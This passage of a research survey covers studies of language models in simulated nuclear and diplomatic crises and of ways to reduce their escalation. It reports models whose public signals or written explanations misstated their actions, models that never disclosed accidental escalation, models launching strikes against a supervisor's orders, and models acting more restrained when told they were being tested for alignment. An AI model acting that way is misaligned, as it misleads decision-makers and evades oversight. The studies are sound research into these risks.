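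Forgiveness alone didn't decide who lost. In the tournament with all three companies' models, Claude 3 Haiku resumed cooperating after 62.6 percent of the rounds in which an opponent had exploited it. That is more than twice the safe limit for a 10 percent chance of ending, yet it grew from four copies to five. GPT-4o mini forgave 47.3 percent of the time and shrank to three copies, while Gemini forgave 9.1 percent of the time and grew to six. Forgiving more often than the limit is dangerous only if another player takes advantage of it.

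Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, with small models that have long since been surpassed, so the company rankings mean little now. The more lasting finding is that models given identical instructions behaved in different ways, and one kept behaving the same way when the situation changed. A military that wants restraint from such a model has to test it against hostile opponents as well as friendly ones. Payne's later nuclear crisis games, in which a restrained model lost when there was no deadline, test the same weakness more closely.

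### Where the game misleads

Every defection in the game is the same size, but real hostile acts range from a radar lock to a sunken ship. The instruction to "do what they did" is unclear if Red hacked a port and Blue has no hackers ready. Someone has to decide what counts as an equal response, and the adversary may rank the acts differently.

The size of the stakes also changes how much forgiveness is safe. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* describes an older experiment with seven sets of payoffs, in which people's cooperation ranged from 26.8 to 77.4 percent. Cooperation was lowest when a player earned 50 points for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −50 for cooperating alone. With those payoffs, one betrayal cancels the gains from 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, and the formula allows Blue to forgive only about one defection in 25.

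An attack that destroys a government ends the game, so no rule about the next round can deter it or repair the damage. A mistaken retaliation on that scale is just as final. Blue can forgive a jammed radio because it can retaliate next time if it was wrong. The game is not a useful guide for responding to a reported missile launch, and Blue has to rely on forces that can survive while it checks the report.

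In the game, both players also know what counts as a defection. After Iran shot down the American drone in June 2019, the two governments disagreed about where it had been flying, so each could have followed tit for tat perfectly and still recorded the other as defecting first.

Generous tit for tat can't fix such a disagreement, because it corrects random errors and this one recurs every time. Suppose Red regards its patrols as routine and Blue counts every one as a hostile act. If both forgive one defection in three, Blue will still retaliate in two rounds out of three and Red in four out of nine, for as long as the patrols continue. Forgiving more would reduce the retaliation, but to stop it the two governments would have to agree on where the patrols may go.

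## How language models behave in simulated crises

Officials facing an international dispute may ask a language model what to do next. Since 2024, researchers have given models control of invented countries, or asked them to advise real ones, and recorded how much force they chose. The models often escalated, but the results depend heavily on how each experiment was designed. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, usually avoided nuclear strikes in one study's open-ended games but launched them in nearly every run of another study.

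### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the results.

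*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five language models in one set of simulated crises escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Most models took violent or nuclear actions, but only rarely. The same paper describes later experiments on 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. Better reasoning did not remove the danger, and models even launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's orders.

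In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI's models of the time simulate the same players. The two groups agreed on a good deal. But as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so the models were poor stand-ins for different kinds of people.

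Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether language models give consistent advice. They had models answer crisis questions in free-form text and found that rewording a prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the decisions. Two officers who gave the same model the same problem could therefore get different plans.

In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and others published a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models' foreign-policy decisions. Seven models differed widely in their recommendations on 400 scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended less escalation than Gemini 1.5 Pro and some of the open models. The models also often recommended more forceful action when advising the United States and Britain than when advising Russia and China.

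Companies have long since replaced all of these models. The 2026 experiments use newer ones, and the two largest studies test them in very different ways.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran long games between GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

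On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal and action only afterwards. The models picked from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a score that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. All-out conventional war scored 100, the first hint of nuclear weapons scored 125, and a single tactical nuclear strike (one on a military target) scored 450.

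The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game. This scoring rewarded a model for going further than its rival, and one that held back while the other side attacked would usually lose ground. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces.

The table shows how often each model reached each level. Every model made 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice.

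| Model | 125 or above | 450 or above | 850 or above | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The most quoted result is that 95 percent of the games involved nuclear weapons. Payne gives that figure, 20 of 21 games, both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with "tactical nuclear use". The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going above 125.

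The second figure counts every game in which either side reached 450 or above, but that range includes two actions, at 850 and 950, that threaten cities without firing anything. The appendix mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat without the fuller effects of nuclear war. If those cases came from three different games with no nuclear strike, the number of games with a strike would fall to 17, or 81 percent, which is still very high.

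The figure also doesn't measure how often the models chose nuclear weapons from turn to turn. Another appendix table lists 28 choices of 450 or above among roughly 650 in the tournament, but it leaves out the final turn of each game. Even if both sides had made such a choice on every final turn, the total would be 70, or about 11 percent. By this count, nuclear strikes or threats against cities were a minority of moves, though most games contained at least one.

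### Accidents that only made things worse

Payne added accidents to represent technical failures and unauthorised actions. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. At 10 percent, a model that makes ten such moves has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

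Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were accidents. In one game it chose a final warning, at 950, and the simulation raised this by one step to 1,000. In the other it chose several tactical strikes, at 725, which its written plan had described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation raised this by three steps, the maximum. The 14 percent in the last column of the table therefore includes no deliberate choice of all-out war by GPT-5.2.

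Claude's zero in the same column is partly luck. Claude reached exactly 850 in 10 of its 14 appearances, and an accidental escalation of two steps from there would also have produced an all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been told that the enemy might attack within hours and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

How the models handled accidents may matter more for crisis stability than the simulated wars. When a model's action was an accident, the game privately notified the model and prompted it to consider disclosing this. No model sent its rival a message saying that an escalation was unintended. The rivals saw only the action and treated it as deliberate. Two tit-for-tat players begin a cycle of retaliation in much the same way, and a short message might have prevented it.

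### No concessions

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in 21 games, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action they did choose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 percent of their moves. The models de-escalated only by using less force.

Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the game gave the models little reason to concede. They could not sign a treaty or trade concessions, and a side that gave ground moved closer to defeat. A model could make a promise like Kennedy's over Cuba, but it could not negotiate anything in return.

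Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made a rival back down, though the reported rates are inconsistent. The main text reports that rivals de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions and 18 percent of those at 450 or above. An appendix table gives 14 percent (4 of 28) for the higher range. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's summary for general readers, applies the 25 percent figure to tactical strikes.

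The models' public signals did not reliably predict what they would do in a serious confrontation. When Claude chose mild actions, they matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but 70 percent of its actions between 200 and 500 were more severe than it had announced. Gemini's signals matched its actions only half the time overall. These mismatches gave rivals good reason to doubt the models' warnings and promises, which can calm a crisis only if the other side has reason to believe them.

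### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four that it played against other models. It kept signalling restraint and acting accordingly, and its rivals learned that they could escalate safely. Previous sections described this kind of exploitation in theory, and GPT-5.2 correctly described it as it happened. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models.

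The other twelve games had a deadline, a fixed turn at which the side with more territory would win. GPT-5.2 played eight of them and won six, including all three against Claude. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It reached 450 or above in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a tactical strike and won.

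The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios differed in other ways. One of the deadline scenarios warned of an imminent nuclear attack. Another said that defeat would bring the execution of the country's leaders and that "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the text. The mineral contest is better evidence, since its description mentions neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 and 725 in its two games there, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. Payne also reports in the appendix that GPT-5.2 held back in the imminent-attack scenario in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, but he gives no figures.

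The effect of a deadline is probably real, but two games are too few to estimate its size reliably. Payne says the tournament's 21 games can show major patterns but can't give statistical confidence in every finding. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, was also older than its two opponents.

A model could pass a safety test by giving restrained answers, then recommend a nuclear strike when given a time limit. This possibility is worrying for designers because real crises often have time limits.

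### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues asked eight language models for one recommendation at a time. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios based on research and data about past crises. Of these, 76 concerned escalation, 25 concerned arms control, 25 concerned whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and 25 concerned how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme. The researchers then inserted different countries and extra sentences, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

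The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3). In the escalation scenarios, they chose from five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The options appeared in random order in each run.

The study's main measure, the nuclear-option rate, is the share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. It ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never chose it.

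An official who judges a model by its usual answer can miss its worst ones. Of the eight models, Gemini recommended no escalation most often, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent.

Restraint in a crisis also did not carry over to other decisions. Claude, one of the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, declined to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini declined in 69 percent of its answers and GLM in 72 percent. Every model advised states against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99 percent of the time.

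### The same question asked five times

All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek was the least consistent model, at 25 percent, and Gemini was the most consistent, at 72 percent. Some disagreement is normal, since a model that gives its most common answer nine times in ten will give it five times in a row only 59 percent of the time. But on 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11 percent, the non-nuclear answers included no escalation at all.

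If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a tester who runs the prompt once has an 80 percent chance of missing it, and one who runs it five times still has a 33 percent chance. Much of DeepSeek's apparent aggression came from this kind of variation between runs, since 78 percent of its answers involving nuclear weapons were to prompts that it sometimes answered without them. A model can also be consistent without being restrained, as Gemini was.

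### Countries, framing and missing options

The nuclear-option rate varied widely with the country receiving the advice. Across the eight models, it averaged 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, the lowest rate. Claude was the only model whose rate was not highest for North Korea. In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, models often recommended more force for the United States than for Russia or China, though those scenarios were not mainly about nuclear weapons.

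Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences bias. Pakistan's doctrine threatens early nuclear use against a conventional attack, so an adviser who ignored this would give bad advice. A quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The same information could cause errors in a model that predicts a rival's behaviour. If the model predicts that North Korea will threaten nuclear use whatever happens, it may classify an ambiguous North Korean move as a nuclear threat.

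Adding sentences to the prompt had a smaller effect. When a prompt stated that the nation's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the nuclear-option rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. A version that mentioned a tactical strike significantly changed only DeepSeek's rate, by 5.4 points.

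The researchers also checked whether their list of options had forced the models to give answers they otherwise wouldn't. They added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts and let the models propose something else. The models took this option in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. Two researchers then matched each of the 40 proposals to the closest original option. For 28 proposals, at least one of the two picked the option the same model had usually chosen before. Of the other 12 proposals, eight moved toward restraint or cooperation and four toward more force.

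This check supports the results on escalation better than those on arms control, where models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, but the only options were "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". Models may therefore have declined to cooperate so often partly because they had no middle option. Nobody has tested the 151 scenarios on human experts, so the benchmark can compare models with each other but can't show whether any of them is too aggressive.

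### A strike with no cost

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested a single decision under much stronger pressure. A model advises Alpha, the only nuclear power in a game against Beta, and Alpha's leaders expect to win. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model chooses one action in the tenth and final round. A nuclear launch eliminates Beta and wins the game at once, with no chance of retaliation. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality.

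Touchent varied how much of a contested resource each side held. One side, Alpha, was losing badly in one version, even with its opponent in another, and certain to win anyway in the third. Each model answered each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a launch.

| Model | Losing, English | Level, English | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
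|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

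When Alpha was already winning, a launch destroyed a country for no strategic gain except certainty, yet four models launched in every English run. Claude Opus never launched when Alpha was winning, but it launched in 90 percent of English runs when Alpha was losing. Like GPT-5.2 in the tournament, it mostly abandoned restraint when the alternative was defeat.

The language of the prompt affected some models but not others. Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs when the sides were level. Gemini Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English when Alpha was winning, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. A military that tests a model only in English might therefore find it more or less aggressive than an ally testing it in another language would.

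Touchent designed the scenario so that a launch was always the winning move, and the prompt presented it as part of an academic game. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but the game format removed this response, which may be the most restrained one a model can give. The launch rates therefore show how models play a game that rewards ruthlessness, and are probably too high as estimates of what the models would recommend to a real government. They do show that most of these models had no firm rule against recommending a nuclear attack on a defenceless country.

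### Models and human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students at American universities who had already played four crisis exercises. The exercises concerned the Arctic, the Middle East, the rivalry over Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a country or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus read the same briefings and chose from the same lists of actions.

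In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students from 25 percent of the time (Grok) to 54 percent (Gemini). In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent, and both the models and the students chose more severe actions. Severity increased most for Gemini and Claude and stayed comparatively stable for ChatGPT, with the students in the middle. These results aren't evidence that the models escalated too much, because the students were not experienced officials and a worsening crisis may call for stronger measures.

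The models' explanations were milder than their actions. The models mostly wrote about stability, coordination and reducing risk, even as their choices became more severe. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland, found a similar mismatch. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the United States, offered dialogue in its explanations while choosing coercive actions. An officer who reads only the explanation could mistake a forceful plan for a cautious one.

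In the Greenland game, all eight models escalated more when the scenario presented the island as something to gain by coercion. The increase was tiny (0.015 on the game's scale) for Claude Opus 4.7, the least escalatory model, and much larger for the Chinese model Kimi. Mistral Large 3 reached the highest escalation score while telling few detectable lies, so a test for deception would not have flagged it.

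### What the experiments measure

The four results for GPT-5.2 below look contradictory, but each comes from a different kind of decision.

| Setting | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Leader in a long game, no deadline | Reached 450 or above in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Leader in a long game, fixed deadline | Reached 450 or above in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Adviser on a single question, with a list of milder options | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
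| Adviser in the last round of a game that a launch wins, in English | Launched in 90 of 90 runs |

Long games give rare choices more chances to occur. Suppose two models each make one decision per turn and choose a nuclear strike 2 percent of the time, regardless of what happened before. In a game of 20 turns, the chance of at least one strike is 55 percent. Models can therefore have low strike rates on single questions and still use nuclear weapons frequently in long games. Decisions in a real game aren't independent, and each side's escalation gives the other a reason to escalate too. Single questions can't measure this effect.

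The model's role also matters. Its choices took effect immediately in Payne's tournament and the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, while in the benchmark and Touchent's game it was an adviser. No human could reject or revise the advice in those last two experiments, so they don't measure how often a model's recommendation would lead to an actual strike. A human reviewer might stop a reckless proposal or accept it because the explanation sounded careful.

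The scores also leave out much of what restraint means. Rivera and colleagues gave every violent non-nuclear action the same score, whether a nation was invading a neighbour or defending itself. Payne scored each game by its highest action, so one strike on a remote base counts as more severe than months of conventional war that might kill more people. The benchmark's nuclear-option rate counts threats and attacks together, although a threat leaves time to stop.

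None of these experiments tests the drone case from earlier sections. Payne's list of actions has no jamming or cyber operations, and the benchmark has no option to ask for more information or send a private message, so the results can't show whether a model would have jammed the drone or waited for a second radar reading. They are relevant to decisions about war but give little guidance on how a model would rank responses to an unidentified object four minutes away.

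### Findings that recur and findings that do not

The most consistent finding is that models' choices depend on framing. Deadlines, the prospect of gaining from coercion, the country receiving advice and the language of the prompt each changed some models' choices. Instability also recurs across studies, from Shrivastava and colleagues' 2024 paper to the 2026 benchmark. Models differ in nearly every experiment, so a result for one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

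All-out nuclear attacks were rare wherever models had a range of other options and the enemy could retaliate. Nuclear threats were much more common, both in Payne's games and in the benchmark. The rarity of all-out attacks therefore offers limited comfort, because a nuclear threat can make a frightened government more likely to strike first.

No model has been consistently the most restrained. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in Payne's open-ended games but launched constantly in Touchent's. Claude Sonnet 4 made strategic nuclear threats more often than the other models in the tournament, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least escalatory model in the Greenland game. Because the Claude results come from different versions in different tests, it is unclear whether the model or the test caused the difference.

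The claim that models are more aggressive than people rests mainly on the comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, and the newer comparison with students doesn't clearly replicate it. The finding that models refuse to make concessions hasn't been replicated either. In the benchmark, models often recommended no escalation, and several proposed conditional cooperation when they could write their own answers.

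The 2026 experiments cover models from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.7, which was available by May 2026. None of them includes the more capable models released since. Payne sees parallels between how his models played and how their predecessors played in his earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which suggests that some tendencies persist. But no experiment here runs several generations of one company's models through the same crisis. A military system also adds its own instructions, documents and tools to the model, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as its users will run it.

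## What makes language models escalate, and what reduces it

A military that wants a more restrained model needs to know why models escalate, because each possible cause calls for a different remedy. Researchers have proposed four causes that predict different results, and more than one may be at work.

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Training texts that dwell on threats | A model escalates in many kinds of game, and less when it draws on different texts |
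| Goals and game design | The same model escalates in one game and holds back in another |
| Training on human preferences | Versions with and without this training behave differently in the same game |
| Lists with few ways to back down | A model escalates less when it can write its own moves |

### Texts about threats and resolve

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the available writing on nuclear crises concentrates on threats, commitment and resolve, the subjects explored by classic authors such as Schelling, Kahn and Jervis. Far fewer writers have explained how to keep an intense conventional war from turning nuclear, how to end a nuclear war after a few strikes, or how to live with defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war.

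Governments add to the imbalance by publicly overstating their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if the adversary believes it. Officials voice their doubts in private, and those conversations probably never reach the training data, so a model could learn the threats without the doubts. Panda and Reddie want strategists to publish more about restraint and off-ramps, partly so that future models can learn from it.

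Their explanation is plausible, but they offer it as practitioners' judgment and have not tested it. The same classic books also explain why frightened governments fire too early, so a model could learn caution from them. And the texts alone can't explain why GPT-5.2 held back in most of Payne's open-ended games but escalated under a deadline, since its training texts were the same in both.

### Goals and the design of the game

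In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the nuclear weapons design laboratory Lawrence Livermore in the United States, describe three trial games with AI players. Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, began in a militarised crisis. In the first game the players set their own aims and avoided war, although with some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson raised the stakes by giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides again found ways to de-escalate, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

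League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives and not from the model's disposition, but they add that a few runs of each game can't settle the matter. At one point they call their work a "three-run study". If that means each game ran only once, and each had an even chance of turning nuclear whatever its rules, the pattern they saw would appear one time in eight. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The players started without assigned goals, and they wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

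They propose an experiment to separate these two factors. Researchers would run one fixed version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times. The model would either set its own goals or receive them, and either write its moves freely or choose from a list. With 400 runs split evenly among the four combinations, each factor could be tested by comparing two groups of 200 runs, enough to measure a difference to within about 10 percentage points.

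League and Dawson go too far when they say that, if the design of the games turns out to cause the escalation, the earlier studies measured the test setup and not the models. A model that resorts to nuclear weapons whenever someone tells it to win has a disposition worth knowing about, since governments give their staff objectives all the time. The experiment also couldn't test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because a single model has the same training texts in every run. League and Dawson have seen some support for that explanation in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where their AI players had France invade Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game.

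Goals may also have contributed to the escalation in earlier work. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues gave the nations goals that could conflict, even in their neutral scenario, which begins without an attack.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides the best evidence that design matters. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini played a game in which every player chose each period to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst as attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while waiting. Each model played each version of the game 20 times, for 80 games per version.

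| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% |

Every version stopped after ten periods at most, so the last row differs from the first only in what the players knew. In the final period, no player has to fear later retaliation, so each expects an attack then and has a reason to attack one period earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. In theory, a known ending therefore makes war more attractive. It did so for these models, much as a deadline did for GPT-5.2.

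The models also differed greatly from one another under identical rules, so the game's design doesn't fully explain the escalation. Players could only attack or do nothing, but letting them send messages cut the share of wars by about a third, even though the messages were not binding and did not change the rewards. Letting models communicate with other players may be an easy way to reduce escalation in simulations, and perhaps in real systems.

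### Training on human preferences

After a model has learned from text, developers usually adjust it toward answers that people rate highly. Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4 both with this preference training and in a base version without it. In their neutral scenario, nuclear actions made up 7.1 percent of the base version's actions and none of the trained version's. The large difference suggests that preference training restrains models. But the base version had also not learned to follow instructions, and the researchers had to leave out its record of past actions because it could take in less text, so some of its violence may have come from confusion.

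Payne suspects that preference training helps explain GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, but outsiders can't prove it. Panda and Reddie, discussing the same experiments, say the training may cause escalation. Both could be true if raters reward mild language as well as giving users what they ask for. The model would then urge caution when a user asks for advice but offer a plan to win when a user demands victory. Testing this would require versions of a current model from before and after the training, which companies rarely release.

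Models may also behave better when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high or low chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated each scenario ten times as it stood and ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

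The extra sentence lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with it. This change happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. They also gave less weight to military victims and economic cost, and it is unclear whether they gave more to civilian victims.

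Adding the sentence to every military prompt could make a model reject war almost regardless of the facts, as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did when its average fell from 26.8 to 0.06. Chupilkin stresses that the experiment doesn't show deception. Nor does it show that preference training is responsible, since a model may take the sentence as a hint about which answer the user wants. Whatever the cause, a model that looks restrained in an announced test may be less restrained in use, which is a problem for anyone buying one.

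### Lists with few ways to back down

A model will attack if attacks are its only options, but the models in the best-known experiments had alternatives. Payne's models never used any of the eight concessions available to them. The models that Rivera and colleagues tested all tended to build up their forces, even though they could disarm and the simulation rewarded disarmament with more soft power and political stability.

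Listing peaceful options is therefore not enough to reduce escalation, especially if choosing them brings defeat closer, as it did in Payne's game. Researchers could separate the effects of the list and the rewards by keeping the list fixed and changing what happens after a concession, for example by having the other side withdraw in return. If models still did not concede, neither the list nor the rewards would explain their behavior well.

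Letting models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list doesn't always make them milder. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models' own proposals mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, and some were more forceful than the model's usual choice. A list may do more harm by leaving out conditional offers than by leaving out surrender, since many crises end when one side offers to pull back if the other does.

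### Lower temperature and a prompt to de-escalate

Users can try to reduce escalation without knowing its cause. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested two methods that need no technical training: changing a setting called temperature and adding a few sentences to the prompt.

A model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing one at random. Temperature controls how often the model chooses less likely words. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its probabilities as they are. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

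Suppose, as a simplification, that a model chooses whole actions this way and assigns probabilities of 70 percent to a message, 25 percent to a show of force and 5 percent to a missile strike. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 88, 11 and 0.5 percent. At 0.01, the model sends the message practically every time. Low temperature removes rare, extreme choices, so it helps if escalation comes from unlucky draws. But if the strike started at 60 percent and the message at 40, a temperature of 0.01 would make the strike practically certain.

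Elbaum and Panter ran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' 14-day simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They ran each version ten times and scored every action. Scores ranged from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, with 0 for leaving things as they are, 4 for posturing and 28 for violence.

| Change | Average score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
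| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added summary of escalation theory | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Prompt to balance aims against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The theory came from a RAND guide for military planners, which ChatGPT had condensed to about 50 words. One point in the summary was that adversaries may misread the model's actions. The more successful prompts asked the model to write private thoughts before acting each day, either about balancing its objectives against unwanted reactions or about ways to de-escalate. Writing a plan for de-escalation evidently affected the model's choices more than reading general advice did, but the de-escalation prompt also came close to giving the model the answer.

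On the last day, the average escalation score was 11.1 with no changes, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt. Both changes cut violent actions by more than 80 percent, but escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version with reported daily scores.

Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt. Without it, each nation averaged 0.08 per simulation, or about six in total across ten runs. The drop may be due to chance, because nuclear actions can cluster in a few runs. If all six happened in two of the ten runs, another ten runs would have about an 11 percent chance of containing none, even without the prompt.

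Elbaum and Panter call their experiment a hard test because Mistral-7B has little safety training, so they expected it to escalate more than the models in the original study. Its average score of 6.37 suggests that it didn't, if the two studies' scores are comparable, since Rivera and colleagues reported 9.8 for GPT-4 and 20.9 for GPT-3.5 in the same scenario. The experiment doesn't show whether the prompts would work on a model that escalates more readily, or on a much larger one.

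A bigger weakness is that Elbaum and Panter left out the scenarios that start with an invasion or a cyberattack. They used the neutral scenario, in which no nation has attacked another at the start and restraint is nearly always right. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A nation that did nothing for 14 days would score zero, better than any result in the table, even if its neighbour had occupied its capital. The experiment therefore can't distinguish good restraint from passivity.

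Elbaum and Panter's results show that researchers should report the temperature and the exact prompt, since changing either can halve a score. The results don't support their broader conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. A low temperature also doesn't reliably prevent escalation across models. As Elbaum and Panter note, the 2025 foreign-policy benchmark used a temperature of 0, and some of its models still recommended far more escalation than others.

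### Fine-tuning, doctrine and a second opinion

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Elbaum and Panter recommend this but did not test it. The closest evidence comes from *DeEscalWild* (2026), a benchmark of encounters between police officers and civilians. Fine-tuning raised the de-escalation scores that two larger models gave to five small ones. However, the small models seem to have written the civilian's replies, while the officer followed standard de-escalation strategies. If so, the result shows that fine-tuning can produce a simulated civilian who is easier to calm, which is little evidence of how it would change a model's advice to a government.

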